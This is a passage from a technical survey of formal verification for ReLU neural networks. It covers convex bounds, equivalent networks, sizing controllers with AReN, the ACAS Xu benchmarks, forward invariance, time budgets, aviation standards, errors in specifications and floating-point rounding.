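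With several inputs, however, they find that some convex and monotone piecewise affine functions have no ReLU network on which the triangle bound is exact, even though it is the tightest convex bound that treats each neuron separately. The maximum of two inputs is both convex and monotone, and the bound of 3/2 for Bollig's network illustrates how the triangle bound loses precision.

Other methods bound several neurons jointly. An ideal version would replace the set of a layer's possible outputs with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. This is exact for networks with one hidden layer, because an affine function has the same maximum on a set and on its convex hull. But the convex hull may be very hard to compute, since verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

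With two layers, the convex hull can lose information. Let the first layer output a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x) for x from −1 to 1, and let the later layers compute min(a, b). Either a or b is always 0, so the output is always 0. The possible pairs (a, b) form two line segments that meet at the origin, and their convex hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Over this triangle, min(a, b) reaches its maximum at (1/2, 1/2), so the upper bound on the output is 1/2.

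Mao and colleagues (2026) prove that treating both layers jointly does not solve the problem in general. For any fixed number of neurons and layers treated jointly, even the best convex bound is inexact on some ReLU networks. It becomes exact if one adds a polynomial number of suitable neurons that leave the network's function unchanged, or if one divides the input set into suitable convex pieces. Bounds that treat each neuron separately do not become exact when neurons are added in this way.

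### Different networks for the same function

The function |x₁| + … + |x₂₀| shows how much the choice of network can matter. Suppose every input lies between −1 and 1, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 22. The usual network has 40 neurons, two for each input. With interval bounds, a verifier gets an upper bound of 2 on each |xᵢ| until it splits on the sign of xᵢ, and 1 afterwards. After splits on s inputs, the bound on the output is 40 − s, so every branch needs 18 splits to reach 22, and the tree has at least 2¹⁸ = 262,144 leaves.

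A second network adds one neuron per input to limit that input's contribution to 1, as in the construction with a single slice. It has 60 neurons and computes the same function on the cube, and its interval bound is exactly 20 without any splits. All 60 neurons are undecided, compared with 40 in the first network, so more undecided neurons do not always mean more work. With triangle bounds, the verifier needs no splits for the first network either. The difference in verification time between two networks therefore also depends on the verifier.

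The ReluSplitter benchmark uses the same effect in the opposite direction. It takes an existing network and specification and produces an equivalent network in which neurons that used to be decided are undecided. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78 percent of these tasks, PyRAT 35 percent and nnenum 11 percent. The starting networks include ACAS Xu, on which α,β-CROWN and nnenum settled every task and PyRAT all but one. The ReluSplitter percentages do not show how much rewriting alone slows verification, because the benchmark also contains the original networks, the rewritten ones have three times the time limit, and Kaulen and colleagues report only totals in their summary.

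The evidence for networks with the same architecture and different weights is similar. The CORA benchmark has nine networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on three sets of images with three methods, two of which aim to make verification easier. The competition reports one combined result for all nine networks, so its results don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the images. Xiao and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4 to 13 times, which is more direct evidence, but it comes from a single verifier in 2019, and their networks also computed different functions. For networks that compute the same function, the difference of 262,144 leaves to one is proven, but only for a network made for the purpose and a verifier with weak bounds.

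## Which result answers which question in safety-critical use

An engineer putting a ReLU network into an aircraft or a machine has to choose an architecture, check the trained network, and plan enough time to repeat the check whenever the network changes. Expressivity results help only with the choice of architecture. Checking the trained network requires a verifier, and complexity theory describes how the time needed for that check can grow.

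### Choosing an architecture

Model predictive control steers a system within limits. At every time step, the controller plans a short sequence of inputs that minimises a cost, applies the first, and plans again from the new state. Engineers have trained neural networks to imitate such controllers since the late 1990s. *AReN* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2019) shows how to choose an architecture for this purpose before training. It assumes that the next state depends linearly on the current state and the input, and that the cost is quadratic. The optimal controller is then a continuous piecewise affine function of the state, so some ReLU network computes it exactly.

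For example, suppose a system has one state variable x and one input u, and its next state is x + u. The input must lie between −1 and 1, and the controller minimises (x + u)² + u². Without the limits, the best input would be −x/2, so the controller chooses 1 for x below −2, −x/2 for x from −2 to 2, and −1 for x above 2.

A limit is active if the best input meets it with equality, and each set of active limits gives one affine function. With ρ limits there are 2^ρ possible sets, or four in the example. Only three of them occur, because an input cannot be 1 and −1 at once, so the controller has three affine functions.

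In larger problems, much of the work of solving for the controller is finding which sets occur. The AReN algorithm avoids this work by keeping every set that could be active for some values of the terms containing the state, even if no state produces those values. Testing a set is then a linear feasibility problem. A solver for logical formulas proposes the largest candidate sets, a linear programming solver tests them, and the algorithm counts all subsets of those that pass. The count may overestimate the number N of affine functions.

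An overestimate does no harm. AReN uses the TLL form, in which surplus neurons can simply duplicate others. (Setting their weights to zero would be a mistake, because the constant function 0 would then enter the minima and maxima.)

With one input, one output and a planning horizon of k steps, the problem has 4k + 2 limits. For k = 5, there are 22 limits and about 4.2 million sets of limits. In their experiments, Ferlez and Shoukry obtained estimates about a tenth of the total number of sets. For a system with 100 state variables, the algorithm estimated more than 300,000 affine functions in less than an hour and a half on an ordinary computer. The estimate depends on the limits, not on the number of state variables.

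However, the architecture also needs M selector sets, and the paper's bound on M may be too small. It applies the cell formula to N hyperplanes, although N functions can have as many as N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes on which two of them are equal. Even this bound exceeds 10³⁸⁹ for a large system with 300,000 functions and 100 state variables, and nobody could build a network with that many selector sets. The experiments measured only the time needed to estimate N.

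AReN's guarantee is therefore practical only for small controllers, and even there the architecture may be larger than necessary. The example controller is max(−1, min(1, −x/2)), which takes six neurons in TLL form. A single hidden layer of two neurons is enough:

u = 1 − max(0, x/2 + 1) + max(0, x/2 − 1).

One neuron cannot represent the controller exactly, because it produces at most two affine pieces and the controller has three. This bound on the number of regions rules out only exact representation. If an approximation is good enough, the engineer needs a bound on the approximation error, such as Telgarsky's.

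A sufficient architecture can still produce an unsafe controller. If the output bias and both output weights of the two-neuron network change sign, the network applies x/2 where it should apply −x/2. From x = 1, the state then moves away from zero, to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.25. AReN guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Even with the right weights, the network is only as safe as the controller it copies, and that controller's safety depends on the engineer's model of the system and choice of limits.

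### Checking the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known example of checking a trained network is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to select one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

The original ACAS Xu system looks up its advisories in five tables, one for each previous advisory, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). Each table stores a score for every advisory in each of nearly 90 million states. The tables take up several gigabytes, which *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes as too much for current avionics.

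The replacement consists of 45 trained networks, nine for each previous advisory. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output. Together, the networks have about 600,000 weights and biases, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

Researchers test ten properties of these networks. One, for example, rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. According to Ladner and colleagues, four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which gives 186 verification problems. Some of these took days in the original 2017 experiments, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 within 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found violations in the other 47. SuperSimple, which does not split,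 proved only 54.

The tools still differ greatly in speed on individual problems. In the 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues, the tools that proved one specification holds took from 2.85 to 76.1 seconds. The tools that found a violation of another specification took from 1.17 to 114 seconds, and the slowest finished just before the time limit.

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the input, but a report that a specification holds depends on the verifier being correct. On the 2026 ACAS Xu problems, nnenum received one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample, ACT received three, and Agate, an early prototype, received 46. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal requiring verifiers to produce a proof when they report that a specification holds. A separate program could then check the proof. Until then, an engineer can reduce the risk of a wrong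 result by using two independently written verifiers.

### Checking a controller together with the system it controls

The same command may be harmless in one state and dangerous in another, so limits on a controller's output do not guarantee that the system stays safe. A set P of states is forward invariant if every state in P leads to a state in P at the next time step. A system that starts in such a set never leaves it, so checking one time step from every state in P gives a guarantee for all later steps.

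When a network f controls a linear system with matrices A and B, the next state after x is Ax + Bf(x). Ferlez and Shoukry check forward invariance with the same linear programs as in ordinary verification, except that each one maximises a linear function of the next state rather than of the network's output.

For the two-neuron controller, let P be the interval from −3 to 3. When x is between −2 and 2, the next state is x/2, which lies between −1 and 1. When x is above 2, the next state is x − 1, which is at most 2. The case of x below −2 is symmetric, so P is forward invariant. If the same network controls a system whose next state is 2x + u, the state 3 leads to 5, which is outside P. In that system, no interval from −c to c with c > 0 is forward invariant.

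Benchmarks of this kind build the controlled system into the network that the verifier receives. Ladner and colleagues describe one called cersyve, with control tasks that have two to six state variables. Its specifications cover the whole permitted state space instead of small neighbourhoods of data points. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck settled all 12 problems, proving six specifications and finding violations of the other six. SuperSimple found the six violations but could not prove any of the specifications that hold, so splitting appears to be essential here.

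Such a proof applies to the model of the system. Another benchmark, on quadrotor stability, replaces the real equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion. A proof for this model does not apply to the aircraft unless somebody also bounds the model's error.

An engineer who knows no invariant set can instead compute which states the system can reach after each time step. This can take many calls to the verifier, which is the reason Ferlez and colleagues give for trading generality for speed. For example, 1,000 pieces of the state space and 20 time steps require 20,000 calls. On one specification in the 2022 competition, Fast BATLLNN took 0.03 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 24.6 seconds. At those speeds, 20,000 calls would take Fast BATLLNN ten minutes and α,β-CROWN more than five days.

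### Planning the time for a check

Complexity theorems show which changes to a network can make verification much slower. For networks of the shape used in ACAS Xu, the main factor in the enumeration bound is n^{Ld}, or 50³⁰. Adding ten neurons to every layer multiplies this factor by about 240. Adding a hidden layer of 50 neurons multiplies it by about 310 million, and adding an input multiplies it by about 16 billion. The hardness results for growing d make it very unlikely that any method avoids the dependence on the number of inputs for all networks. An engineer who can choose between a controller with five inputs and one with ten therefore has a theoretical reason to prefer five.

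These factors describe an upper bound on running time, but the ACAS Xu results show that actual running times need not follow it. A verifier may therefore finish within its time limit even if the problem is NP-hard or the bound is huge, and it may still time out when the bound is polynomial.

Measurements on similar networks are a better basis for a time budget. Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be provably robust. He tested each on 10,000 images using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table lists the share of runs that reached the limit.

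| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2.36% | 4.01% |

Widening the network more than doubled the share of timeouts in one case and made almost no difference in another. On CIFAR-10, allowing larger changes to the images led to fewer timeouts, even though the input sets were larger. The networks for the two sizes of change had different weights, and those for the larger size were much less accurate on ordinary images (about 57 percent instead of 84 percent). No theorem about the architecture alone could have predicted this pattern.

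The 2,994 runs that timed out took 832 hours of computing time without producing an answer, so a budget should include a plan for timeouts. A timeout does not show that a specification is false. After one, the engineer can divide the input set into smaller parts, retrain the network to make it easier to verify, or restrict the system to conditions for which a proof exists.

### Guidance and standards

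Guidance for aviation and for AI robustness mainly concerns the trained model. In the second issue of its machine learning guidance, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the model's operating conditions and to show that the trained model is stable and robust. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint process standard for aircraft systems with machine learning (ARP6983 and ED-324).

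A verifier's result can serve as evidence of whether a network meets requirements of this kind. The maximum number of regions an architecture can attain is the same whether the weights are safe or unsafe, so it can't serve as such evidence.

A benchmark from Collins Aerospace shows what such evidence may look like. It contains three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor data. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of specification:

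- Robustness: the estimate must change little when 2 to 16 sensor values change by 5 to 40 percent.
- Monotonicity: the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain inputs shift by 5 to 20 percent.
- Range: whenever the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range too.

In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems. The specification holds in 45 of them and is violated in 17. The robustness and monotonicity specifications apply only around individual points from a test set, so proving them for many points still leaves the inputs in between unchecked.

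### Errors in the specification

A verifier checks a network against a given specification but doesn't check the specification itself, and this limitation matters for the ACAS Xu networks. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of states where it advises "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where it requires a turn.

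A different advisory is not necessarily dangerous, since a strong left turn may avoid a collision as well as a weak one. But *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the networks in closed loop and concludes that the compression is unsafe. It uses backward reachability, which starts from unsafe states and finds earlier states that lead to them. Proofs of properties of individual networks do not rule out collisions, because the properties concern single advisories and a collision depends on a sequence of them.

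Boniol and colleagues avoid the approximation by replacing the tables with binary decision diagrams, which test the input one bit at a time and store identical parts only once. The diagram for one of the five tables has 483,638 nodes and gives the same advisory as the table in every state, though it doesn't store the scores. Checking a property takes a few operations on the diagrams. This method settles whether the compressed version matches the table, but the table itself may still give bad advice.

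The input set can also be narrower than its description suggests. In a benchmark for indoor robots described by Ladner and colleagues, the specifications require a classifier to give the same answer when the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof covers vibration at most. Another benchmark concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are not human. A program generates variations of a question, and another network converts each into a vector of 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box that contains these vectors. The proof doesn't apply to any phrasing whose vector lies outside the box.

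### Rounding in the deployed code

A specification that holds in exact arithmetic may fail when the deployed code rounds. For example, in exact arithmetic the network max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x) outputs 1 for every x ≥ 0. The common 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217, so at x = 16,777,216 the computer rounds x + 1 back to x, and the network outputs 0.

Errors this large are unusual, but small ones matter when an output is close to its limit. Until 2025, the verification competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because one tool could prove the original specification while another found a violation of the relaxed one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. The organisers then compute the network's output for that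 input with a fixed version of one program. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise tools that report a proof.

This makes the scoring reproducible, but the answer can still depend on the program that runs the network, since different software may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. For deployment, an engineer can prove a stricter limit and show separately that the rounding error is no larger than the margin. If the limit is 3 and rounding changes the output by at most 0.01, it is enough to prove that the exact output never exceeds 2.99. For networks that compute with 8-bit numbers, verifying the quantised network itself is more direct.

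### Questions and results

| Question | Result that answers it | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Is the architecture too small to compute the required function exactly? | An upper bound on its number of affine regions, if the function needs more | "It can produce enough regions, so it can compute the function." |
| Is the architecture large enough? | An explicit construction or a sizing theorem such as AReN's | "Suitable weights exist, so training will find them." |
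| Does this trained network meet the specification? | A proof or a violation for its actual weights | "The verifier timed out, so the network is unsafe." |
| Does the controller keep the system in a safe set? | A forward-invariance check that includes a model of the system | "Every command is within its limits, so the system is safe." |
| How might the cost of a check grow with the network or the number of inputs? | Complexity theorems for the worst case, and measurements on similar networks | "NP-hard means that it will time out", or "polynomial means that it will finish." |
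| Is the specification right? | Neither kind of result; it takes closed-loop analysis, simulation and expert review | "All the properties hold, so the system is safe." |
| Does the deployed code behave like the verified network? | A bound on rounding errors, or verification of the quantised network | "The proof covers the network, so it also covers the code." |
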